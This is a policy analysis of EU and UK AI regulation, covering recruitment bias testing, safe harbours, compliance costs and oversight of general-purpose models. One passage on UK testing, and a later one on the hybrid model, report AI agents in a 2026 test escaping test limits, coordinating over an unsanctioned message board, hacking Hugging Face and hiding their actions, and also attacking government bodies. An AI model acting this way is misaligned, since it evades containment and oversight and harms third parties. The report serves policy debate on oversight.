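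The hybrid could give the applicant the missing figures. If the code required employers to disclose shortlisting rates by age group on request, she might learn that the software had shortlisted 30 of 200 younger applicants (15 per cent) and 4 of 80 over the age of 50 (5 per cent). That difference would probably be enough to make the employer justify its criteria. The statute could also let a tribunal presume discrimination if the employer had kept no records. The EU or the UK could adopt these rules without a hybrid, but they fit naturally in a recruitment code because they would make little sense for a medical scanner.

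### How a safe harbour makes a vague duty usable

A programmer can't work out what to test from a duty to avoid unfair bias. Under a rule of thumb in American federal guidelines adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the highest rate for any group. Software that shortlists 20 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women fails this test, because 15 is 75 per cent of 20. It would just pass if it shortlisted 16 of every 100 women.

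A usable code needs to specify how much data a firm must test. If the software treated men and women alike, a test with 100 of each would still show a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With 2,000 of each, this would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. The code could therefore set a minimum sample size, a limit on the gap, and the steps a firm must take if the gap exceeds it, such as removing a criterion that explains the gap but is unrelated to the job.

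Under the statute, a firm that had run the test and acted on the result could not be fined for unfair bias, even if a regulator later preferred a different measure. This would also help the regulator, because checking whether a firm has followed a procedure takes less expertise than deciding from scratch whether its software is fair. Firms with unusual products could still comply another way, but they would have to explain why their method was good enough.

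The AI Act already contains a narrow safe harbour for companies in regulatory sandboxes. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant that acts in good faith and follows the agreed plan, but the participant remains liable for any harm it causes. Raposo thinks this offers companies too little in return for close supervision. She may be right about sandboxes, which are voluntary and can be postponed by countries until August 2027 under the amendments. For recruitment, though, limiting the protection to fines is sensible, because the London firm would know that it was safe from fines and a rejected applicant could still sue the employer.

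### How safe harbours fail

Firms may follow the procedure without serving its purpose. The London firm could pass the four-fifths test with data on graduates applying to banks, then sell the software to a Munich employer that hires warehouse staff. It could also adjust the shortlist until it passed, adding women whom the employer was unlikely to hire. A code can reduce these risks by requiring firms to run a new test for each type of job and to count the people hired as well as those shortlisted.

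A required procedure can achieve little when firms decide for themselves whether it applies, as New York City's experience shows. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders could not tell. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

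Established companies may write the code to suit themselves. A large recruitment platform could propose that every provider test its software on 50,000 past hiring decisions, which the platform has and the London firm does not. The proposal would be hard to dismiss as self-serving because larger samples are better. A regulator could solve this by collecting test data that any firm may use, but it would need money. It should also publish the names and employers of the people who draft the code, which the EU's standards bodies have not had to do.

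The most serious danger is that the safe harbour weakens the claims of people who are harmed. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that this approval blocked his claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A recruitment code could have a similar effect if following it were a complete defence. An applicant would then have to prove that the firm had not followed the code, even if she could show that the software treated older people unfairly.

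Employers would probably still ask for a complete defence, because a tribunal claim may worry them more than a regulator's fine. Legislators could offer more limited protection instead, under which a tribunal might accept compliance with the code as evidence that an employer had acted carefully, but would still ask whether the employer could justify the result.

### If the software also interviews applicants

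Suppose the London firm adds an automated interviewer that asks questions by video and scores the answers. In Munich the software remains high-risk, but some of its duties start sooner. The Act's transparency rules already apply, so the interviewer must make clear that it is a machine unless this is obvious. The ban on reading emotions at work is also in force, and the Commission's guidance extends it to job candidates.

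The firm therefore has to check what the interviewer measures. It may score a written transcript for relevant experience, subject to the high-risk rules, but it may not score enthusiasm from a candidate's voice or face. According to the European Commission, detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but using the smile to infer happiness is. Calling the result an "attitude" makes no difference. The German authority could act against a banned feature straight away, without waiting for December 2027.

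In Manchester, no specific ban applies to software that analyses emotions in job interviews, although the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one. The ICO warned in 2022 that this kind of technology was immature and could discriminate, so a firm that sold it would have had notice that it might be investigated. If the software rejects people without meaningful human involvement, the employer must offer the safeguards required for automated decisions.

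The London firm's legal risk rises too. According to Pinsent Masons, the Jurisdiction Taskforce thought the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the harm it causes. The Manchester employer can use this when it negotiates the contract. If the firm built the interviewer on another company's general-purpose model, the employer will usually find it harder to recover anything from that company, because the taskforce thought developers of such models would not normally be liable for harm they could not foresee.

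Some applicants would find their cases easier to prove. A candidate with a stammer knows that the interview took place, and may have asked for more time and been refused. British law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants if they know, or should know, about the disability. The candidate would have to show that the interview put him at a substantial disadvantage and that the employer failed to take a reasonable step to avoid it, but he would not need figures for other people with stammers. The 55-year-old who suspects age bias would still need group figures, and would now need them for two stages instead of one.

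Under the hybrid, the statute would apply to the AI interviewer from the first day, but the recruitment code might not mention interviews. In that case, the safe harbour should cover only the CV ranking, because otherwise the firm could use a test of its old product to avoid a fine for its new one. The regulator would have to add rules on recordings, accents and disability, and require separate logs for each stage so that a rejected applicant could find out whether the ranking or the interview was the reason.

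## What the rules cost and whether they slow innovation

Articles about the AI Act often put its cost for a high-risk system at either about €29,300 a year or between €23,850 and €40,400 per system. These figures cover different work by different kinds of firm, so they are not competing estimates of the same cost. Both are forecasts, since no firm has had to meet the high-risk duties yet.

### Where the €29,300 comes from

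SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* puts the yearly cost of compliance for one AI model at €29,277, including €10,733 for robustness and accuracy and €7,764 for human oversight. All three figures match those in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Researchers from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone did that work in late 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act.

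The researchers divided each requirement into office tasks, such as checking data and holding meetings, and estimated how long each would take. The total was 343 hours, or €10,977 at the average wage of €32 an hour in the information and communication industry. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a specialist's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for other purchases.

The total is for one "AI unit", which means €170,000 of development spending rather than a single product. Compliance therefore costs about 17 per cent of the system's development cost each year. A system that cost €1.7 million to develop would count as ten units, and compliance would cost about €293,000 a year.

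The estimate is too high for a firm that already does some of the work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17 per cent applies in full only to a company that meets none of the requirements, and most developers already do some accuracy testing. But the estimate may be too low for other firms. Experts told the researchers that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling all the labour costs would raise the total to about €53,000. The estimate also leaves out later additions, such as reporting serious incidents, because it was based on five requirements from a 2020 white paper.

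### The cost of a quality system

The same researchers estimated separate costs for the quality management system and the conformity assessment, which are much higher. A firm of 100 people with no quality system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get its first product through the assessment, then €71,400 a year. A firm that only had to upgrade its existing system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 at the start.

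These figures came mainly from two interviews with a health software expert at Philips. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought the figures were the most realistic available. They suit medical devices better than recruitment software because they include €68,100 to €105,150 for outside audits and reviews, which recruitment software firms can avoid because they assess themselves.

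The official cost estimates were far lower. A table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives initial costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application and recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) that the Commission had used the study as its main source but excluded some categories of cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said it would be "misleading" to include the cost of quality systems because most companies making AI already had them. That is plausible for makers of medical devices but much less so for start-ups.

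Critics of the Act made the opposite mistake. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, calculated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the think tank seemed to have applied the 17 per cent to all AI spending, although the researchers had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. They put the total cost for 2025 at €1.5 billion, about 2 per cent of the AI investment they projected for that year.

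The larger number is still used, as in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which also claims that a 50-person firm would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The 2020 research gave a lower first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of that size without a quality system. The technology industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE claimed in *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery out of the Act's main rules would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year. On the 2020 research's figures, a machinery maker with 50 staff and an existing quality system would have paid only €159,000 to €202,000, so the €600,000 is best read as a lobby group's upper limit.

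### The €23,850 to €40,400 range

The other estimate is harder to trace. The South Korean article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) summarises an opinion piece by Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. Haak attributed the range to a Commission estimate of April 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the same numbers. Neither article names the Commission document, so readers can't check the wages or hours behind the range, or whether firms would pay it once or every year.

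According to both articles, the figure is the extra cost for systems that already have to meet product-safety and quality-management rules. It includes working out how the Act classifies the system and adapting existing procedures. A maker of diagnostic software could use it as a rough guide, but not the London firm that ranks CVs, which may have no quality system to adapt. Mills says such firms will pay more.

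### A firm of ten and a firm of a thousand

Suppose a firm of ten people sells one high-risk system and a firm of a thousand sells ten, and each system cost €170,000 to build. The researchers treated about half the cost of setting up a quality system as fixed and let the rest rise with the number of staff. Their formula only covers firms of up to 100 employees, so the table uses an assumed figure for the larger firm, three times their highest first-year figure for a firm of 100.

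| Cost | Ten people, one system | A thousand people, ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| The five requirements, each year | €29,277 (€2,928 per employee) | €292,770 (€293 per employee) |
| A new quality system and outside checks, first year | €177,000 to €252,000 (€17,700 to €25,200 per employee) | About €1.2 million (€1,200 per employee) |
| The April 2026 range, for firms that already have a quality system | €23,850 to €40,400 (€2,385 to €4,040 per employee) | €238,500 to €404,000 (€239 to €404 per employee) |

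The first and third rows differ by a factor of ten only because the small firm has ten times as many systems per employee. The gap in the second row is due more to firm size, because even a tiny firm needs written procedures and someone to maintain them.

If the small firm sells recruitment software, it avoids the outside checks, and its first-year cost falls to between €130,000 and €185,000. The researchers included a full-time compliance officer at €62,400 a year, whom a firm of ten would be unlikely to hire. The Act lets firms scale the quality system to their size, so a founder might do the job part-time. Without the officer's salary, the cost would still be €68,000 to €123,000, more than the €64,000 a year the researchers assumed for a data scientist.

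They did not estimate the cost of delay, which could exceed the cost of the paperwork. If the ten employees each earn €64,000 a year, a three-month wait for approval costs €160,000 in pay, over five times the €29,277. Delay mainly affects products that need an outside assessment. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *responding to criticisms of the Annex I merger* (2026), only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. If the work were spread evenly, each would have to check more than twice as many AI devices than if all 44 took part.

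The group also claims that these products need two separate assessments, although one approved body can cover both. Companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act, so a cost estimate for the Act alone may miss their bigger problem.

### Whether the Act has slowed innovation

Firms can react to a law before it applies. Some businesses told the researchers in 2020 that they might avoid regulated systems altogether. That would reduce the total cost of compliance, so a low total could mean that firms had abandoned useful products. Gikay objects that a fixed list also covers harmless systems, and the public gains no safety when firms abandon those.

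Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act could deter American investment because fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's annual revenue was $281.7 billion, so the maximum fine of 7 per cent would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year its AI business was on course to bring in. But that maximum applies only to banned practices, which a company can avoid.

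Nagrath doesn't measure changes in investment, and some of the article's figures suggest that Europe's weakness has other causes. About 70 per cent of the foundation models built since 2017 came from the United States, but the Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025. American chatbots also received more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic in 2025, so EU law has not kept them out.

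EU regulation may have delayed some AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple gave British iPhone users a local version of its AI features in December 2024, but users in the EU waited until the end of March 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The AI Act did not cause either delay. The text of the law does not fully explain Bard's delay either, because Britain had almost the same data protection rules as the EU at the time.

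The best evidence that EU technology law can reduce innovation concerns the GDPR. In a 2022 paper, the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Supporters of the AI Act should take this seriously, but it is weak evidence of a UK advantage, since the GDPR applied there too and the AI Act's main duties cover a much narrower group of products.

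Adoption figures also don't show whether the rules slow innovation. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Britain's Office for National Statistics reported about 23 per cent that September, but its survey includes smaller firms and asks different questions. Within the EU, the share ranged from about 5 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. Both countries are covered by the same AI Act, so a gap that large must come from other things, such as skills, wages and types of firm.

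Comparing the EU with the UK will remain a difficult way to measure the Act's effects after December 2027. The two differ in language, energy prices and access to investors, and many British firms will have to follow the Act to sell in the EU, so British results won't show what would have happened without it. Economists could get a better answer by comparing similar products, only some of which the Act treats as high-risk. For example, AI that prices health insurance is high-risk, while AI that prices motor insurance is not. If launches of health insurance AI fell after the duties began and launches of motor insurance AI did not, the Act would be a likely cause.

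### Growth duties and public trust

A growth duty obliges a regulator to consider economic growth alongside its main job. Many British regulators have had one since 2017, and in 2023 Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness.

The problem that Smakman and Davies warn about could arise in lending. If the FCA considered making banks retest their credit models every year, the banks could immediately estimate what the tests would cost, but most borrowers refused by a faulty model would not know they had anything to complain about. An objective to support growth gives the FCA another reason to listen to the banks.

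Their case studies are better evidence of how this can happen than of how often it does, and the FCA's new objective was only about a year old when they were published. They also don't show that removing growth duties would increase innovation. But they undermine the assumption that a regulator can pursue growth without giving up some of its safety work.

Smakman and Davies also argue that independent checks build confidence in new technology. The reasoning resembles George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars. A hospital that can't tell which software was built carefully has no reason to pay extra for careful work, so careful developers lose sales. A reliable minimum standard lets the hospital buy with less risk.

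This argument seems stronger for organisations than for individuals. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use AI they don't trust. A hospital has more to lose from a bad choice. But Ricardo Baptista Leite, who runs the health organisation HealthAI, warned that tools that meet both the AI Act and medical device law can still fail if nobody has arranged reimbursement, purchasing or staff.

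### British firms that sell in the EU

Because the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, British firms that sell in the EU must follow it. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm writing for American businesses, gives the example of online learning software with EU users, whether sold directly or through resellers. The EU buys about two fifths of Britain's exports, so many of the firms that might benefit from lighter British rules will have to meet the EU's anyway.

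This weakens the argument that a separate UK regime saves firms money. From December 2027, the London firm has to test its software for bias and build in logs before it can sell to Munich. It could offer Manchester a version without the testing and logs, but maintaining two versions would probably cost more than it saved. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". Most of the savings go to firms that sell only in Britain. Many of these are small, so the savings could matter a good deal to them.

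The EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU does not show that Britain should copy it. British exporters currently comply with only one set of AI-specific duties, because Britain has none of its own. They would face double compliance only if Parliament added duties that differed from the EU's, so the risk comes from bad legislation rather than the present approach. A separate regime can also have benefits unrelated to cost, such as letting Britain act sooner on a new danger. The Act also does little for people in Britain. An employer in Manchester, for example, generally has no duty under it to tell job applicants about the AI software it uses.

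### Shared standards and mutual recognition

A UK hybrid could avoid much of the duplication without the EU's help. Parliament could let firms use European standards to show they meet British duties, so that following EN 18286 would count in both the UK and the EU. It could also accept an EU declaration of conformity as proof of compliance with the matching parts of a UK statute. Britain already accepts the CE mark indefinitely for many products, including toys and machinery.

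Accepting EU paperwork has two drawbacks for the UK. Most providers of recruitment software will assess their own compliance, so a British regulator would need to keep the power to test a product and order it off the market. Protection in Britain would also weaken whenever the EU weakened its rules. If Parliament had tied UK duties to the Act in 2025, the EU's postponement could have delayed those duties by 16 months too.

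Mutual recognition would require the EU's agreement, and it can mean two different things.

| Arrangement | What a British exporter would avoid | What the EU would have to agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Britain uses European standards | A second set of tests | Nothing |
| Britain accepts EU declarations | A second assessment for the UK market | Nothing |
| The EU accepts checks by British bodies | Hiring an assessment body in the EU | An agreement that lets British bodies assess products against EU rules |
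| The EU accepts British rules as equivalent | Most separate work for the EU market | A treaty or a change to the Act, after judging that UK law protects people as well |

Article 39 of the AI Act already provides for the third arrangement. If a country has an agreement with the EU, its assessment bodies can assess AI systems, provided the bodies meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Britain asked the EU to recognise its assessment bodies during the Brexit trade talks in 2020, and the EU refused. An agreement now would help a British maker of diagnostic software, especially since so few EU bodies are seeking approval. It would save the London firm nothing on its CV software, because that software doesn't need an outside assessment and the EU accepts a foreign provider's own declaration.

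The EU could not currently accept British rules on recruitment software as equivalent, because Britain has no matching duties that apply before the software is sold. If Parliament introduced such duties, the EU would probably still want Britain to follow later changes to the AI Act and accept how the Court of Justice interprets it. Britain accepted similar conditions in May 2025 for a planned agreement on food safety. Applied to AI, these conditions would remove much of the freedom that supporters of a separate UK regime want to keep.

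Recognition can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the product. In 2021, the EU stopped updating the medical device part of its recognition agreement with Switzerland during a wider dispute about their relationship. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their devices.

A hybrid can limit double compliance more simply by putting extra British duties on the organisations that use AI in Britain. If a recruitment code made the Manchester employer disclose shortlisting rates by age group, the London firm might have to add a report to its software, but it would not need a second conformity assessment.

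## Who should control general-purpose models

Putting duties on the organisations that use AI works less well when the fault lies in a model that thousands of them share. If a hospital, a bank and a law firm all buy software built on the same large language model, three regulators each supervise one customer, but none supervises the company that trained the model. That company treats no patients, lends no money and gives no legal advice, so it may fall outside every sector's rules.

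### Models without a fixed use

Regulators had an easier job when developers trained each model for one task. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) mention a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre and did much worse on scans from another. A medical regulator could examine such a model together with its use. In the 2020s developers began to train single models on enormous amounts of varied data and adapt them to many tasks, so one flaw can now appear in every product built on the same model.

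These models were hard to fit into the AI Act too. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what they were for, and a general-purpose model isn't for anything in particular. Legislators were still discussing the draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament added rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged Parliament's position, and negotiators reached a compromise that December after 36 hours of talks.

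The final Act drops the term "foundation model". It covers any model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gstrein and colleagues think this vague definition gives the law flexibility but will need more interpretation.

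### The Act's duties for model providers

Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. All four duties concern information and copyright, so a provider can meet them even if its model is mediocre.

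Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which is the danger of large-scale harm that can spread through the products built on a model. For example, a model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The provider must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

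The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.1 × 10^25, just over it.

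A provider whose model crosses the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on viral genomes could be more dangerous than a large chatbot, and might not count as general-purpose. Training methods also improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new statute, which should help if it acts quickly enough.

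### The code of practice

The Act states the duties in a few lines, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and explain why. It has to examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. If it learns that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company normally has five days to report the breach.

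About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the duties behind it and show the AI Office another way of doing so. The code is a weaker safe harbour than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it can consider their commitments when setting fines.

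### What the AI Office can do

The office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, or appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall the model. But providers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

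The reported uses of these powers so far are the autumn's information requests and questions about safety incidents, not orders or fines.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK's AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests models before and after release, by agreement with the companies. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

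Access can also depend on the US government. The White House decided this year to block British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision in October, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day, Narayan told Parliament that the British government had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain access" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then, AISI was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

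AISI can't stop a release if a test goes badly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was only advice, whereas in the EU, ignoring a formal demand to reduce a risk can lead to a fine.

An incident in July 2026 increased the pressure for stronger measures. According to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), OpenAI agents got past the limits of an internal test, using an unsanctioned message board to communicate, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also took steps to hide what they had done. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were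 on reporting such incidents.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which the government still hasn't introduced. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives it the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power by mid-October, according to Rough.

Narayan defended not legislating by telling an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law prevented the training. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The lawyer John Buyers replied that this overstated the law, since a developer that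 trains on unlicensed material generally risks a civil claim from the owners, not a criminal charge.

The argument also leaves out the main danger to Britain, which comes from models that companies train abroad. Getty Images, for example, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in the English courts, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

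### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government first moved towards binding powers over developers through a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyberattacks and loss of control, including how organisations should report near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and consultation and secondary legislation are to follow.

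*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader power. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

Smith's opinion article opposes the clause, so it focuses on the furthest the power could go. But the two accounts are compatible. A minister who wants to know why an AI agent shut down a pumping station would need to see the developer's records and perhaps test the model.

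The clause extends a sectoral law to the developer through its customers. This has a practical advantage, because Parliament doesn't have to define which models are dangerous in general. But because the clause only covers threats to essential services, it probably wouldn't apply to the London recruitment firm's supplier if its model treated job applicants unfairly. Developers will also have no detailed duties until ministers make the regulations. A fine would be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no staff or assets in Britain.

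Smith also objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such a wide power, and predicted that 26 October would be the only real chance. MPs got another chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and table another amendment committing ministers to review whether the bill should cover government services.

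### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from current representatives of the large developers. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

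The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. A developer can withhold a model from the institute before release, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the institute's. The table pairs each of the ten gaps the committee found with the nearest EU rule.

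| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Under the code, developers set their own thresholds and justify them |
| No statutory power to get access to models | The AI Office can demand access |
| No independent check of safety claims | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | The code covers development, but the Act largely excludes models that never reach the market |
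| No safety evidence before release | A report to the AI Office under the code, but no approval |
| No mandatory incident reports | Binding for models with systemic risk |
| No power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No separate rule, but open models with systemic risk have the full duties |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Product liability law, outside the AI Act |
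| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

The EU at least partly addresses almost every gap, but it addresses several of them through the voluntary code. Its approach is weakest on what happens inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began.

Filling the ten gaps would take something close to a regulator, with the power to demand access, receive incident reports and order a developer to stop. The committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". Giving AISI these powers would be quick, because it already has the specialists. But companies now show it unreleased models partly because it can't punish them, and they might share less with a body that could. Parliament could instead leave the testing with AISI and give another body the power to act on the results, as aviation does with accident investigators and safety regulators.

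The committee also argues that elected governments should decide how much risk society accepts. At present, developers make most of these decisions in Britain and, to a large extent, under the EU's code. A statute could at least name the worst outcomes, which no developer may risk, and leave the technical tests to a code.

### International agreement first

On 30 November, the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed further laws, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit that November.

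The compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered other countries its expertise.

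There is a good case for starting with a G20 agreement, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and British law has limited reach over them. An agreement would also spare developers from running different tests for each country. But it needs both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the agreement or weaken it until it required nothing new.

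Timing is another problem. The summit is almost a year away, and *Business Quarter* reports that Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. He also acknowledged that the cyber bill doesn't cover the wider problems with AI. Existing specialist regulators have little hold over model developers, but *Business Quarter* reports that the government stressed their role when it answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November. Campaigners, however, wrote on 1 December that they had seen no reply.

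Britain would also be asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed itself. It has no general rule requiring developers to report incidents or admit independent testers, which are two of the four guardrails. A short domestic law on those points would not conflict with an international agreement, and it would let British negotiators describe rules that already worked. Similar duties have formally applied in the EU since August 2025, and most of the large American developers signed its code of practice.

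### What acting alone could cost

Smith argues that Britain shouldn't risk annoying foreign developers because it has no general-purpose developer of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) Losing access to the newest models would hurt security as well as business. In October, for instance, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate about 70 per cent of websites use.

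In two pilots, government departments used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 codebases, according to Narayan. If attackers had gained access to a new model several months before British defenders, they might have used some of those vulnerabilities to break in.

The evidence that regulation causes delays is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no general AI law, so its 7 per cent may be due to data protection, online safety rules or ordinary commercial decisions. If EU regulation caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it delayed or stopped four more releases in every hundred. A duty to report incidents would probably cause less delay, since it takes effect only after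 something has gone wrong.

Staying voluntary didn't protect AISI's access. The White House blocked British testers even though they had no binding powers. A legal power of inspection could make another dispute more likely, but it would also give Britain leverage, because a developer that wants British customers would have a reason to cooperate.

### General rules for models, sector rules for uses

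One hybrid would give a central body responsibility for the models and leave their uses to sector regulators. The EU has moved some way towards this, with the AI Office overseeing models and mostly national authorities overseeing uses. In Britain, the regulator for advanced AI that Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed could oversee the models while the medicines and financial regulators continued to oversee uses in their sectors.

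The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for the general-law half of the hybrid. The agents harmed another technology company during a test. No patient, borrower or job applicant was involved, so no sector regulator had an obvious reason to be. Breese lists further reports of agents from American developers attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A rule about how developers contain their agents might have prevented these incidents, which rules for hospitals or banks would not have done.

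The argument for leaving specific uses to sector regulators concerns accuracy. A central body can test whether a model produces made-up facts, but a medical regulator is needed to decide how often this is acceptable in a patient's notes.

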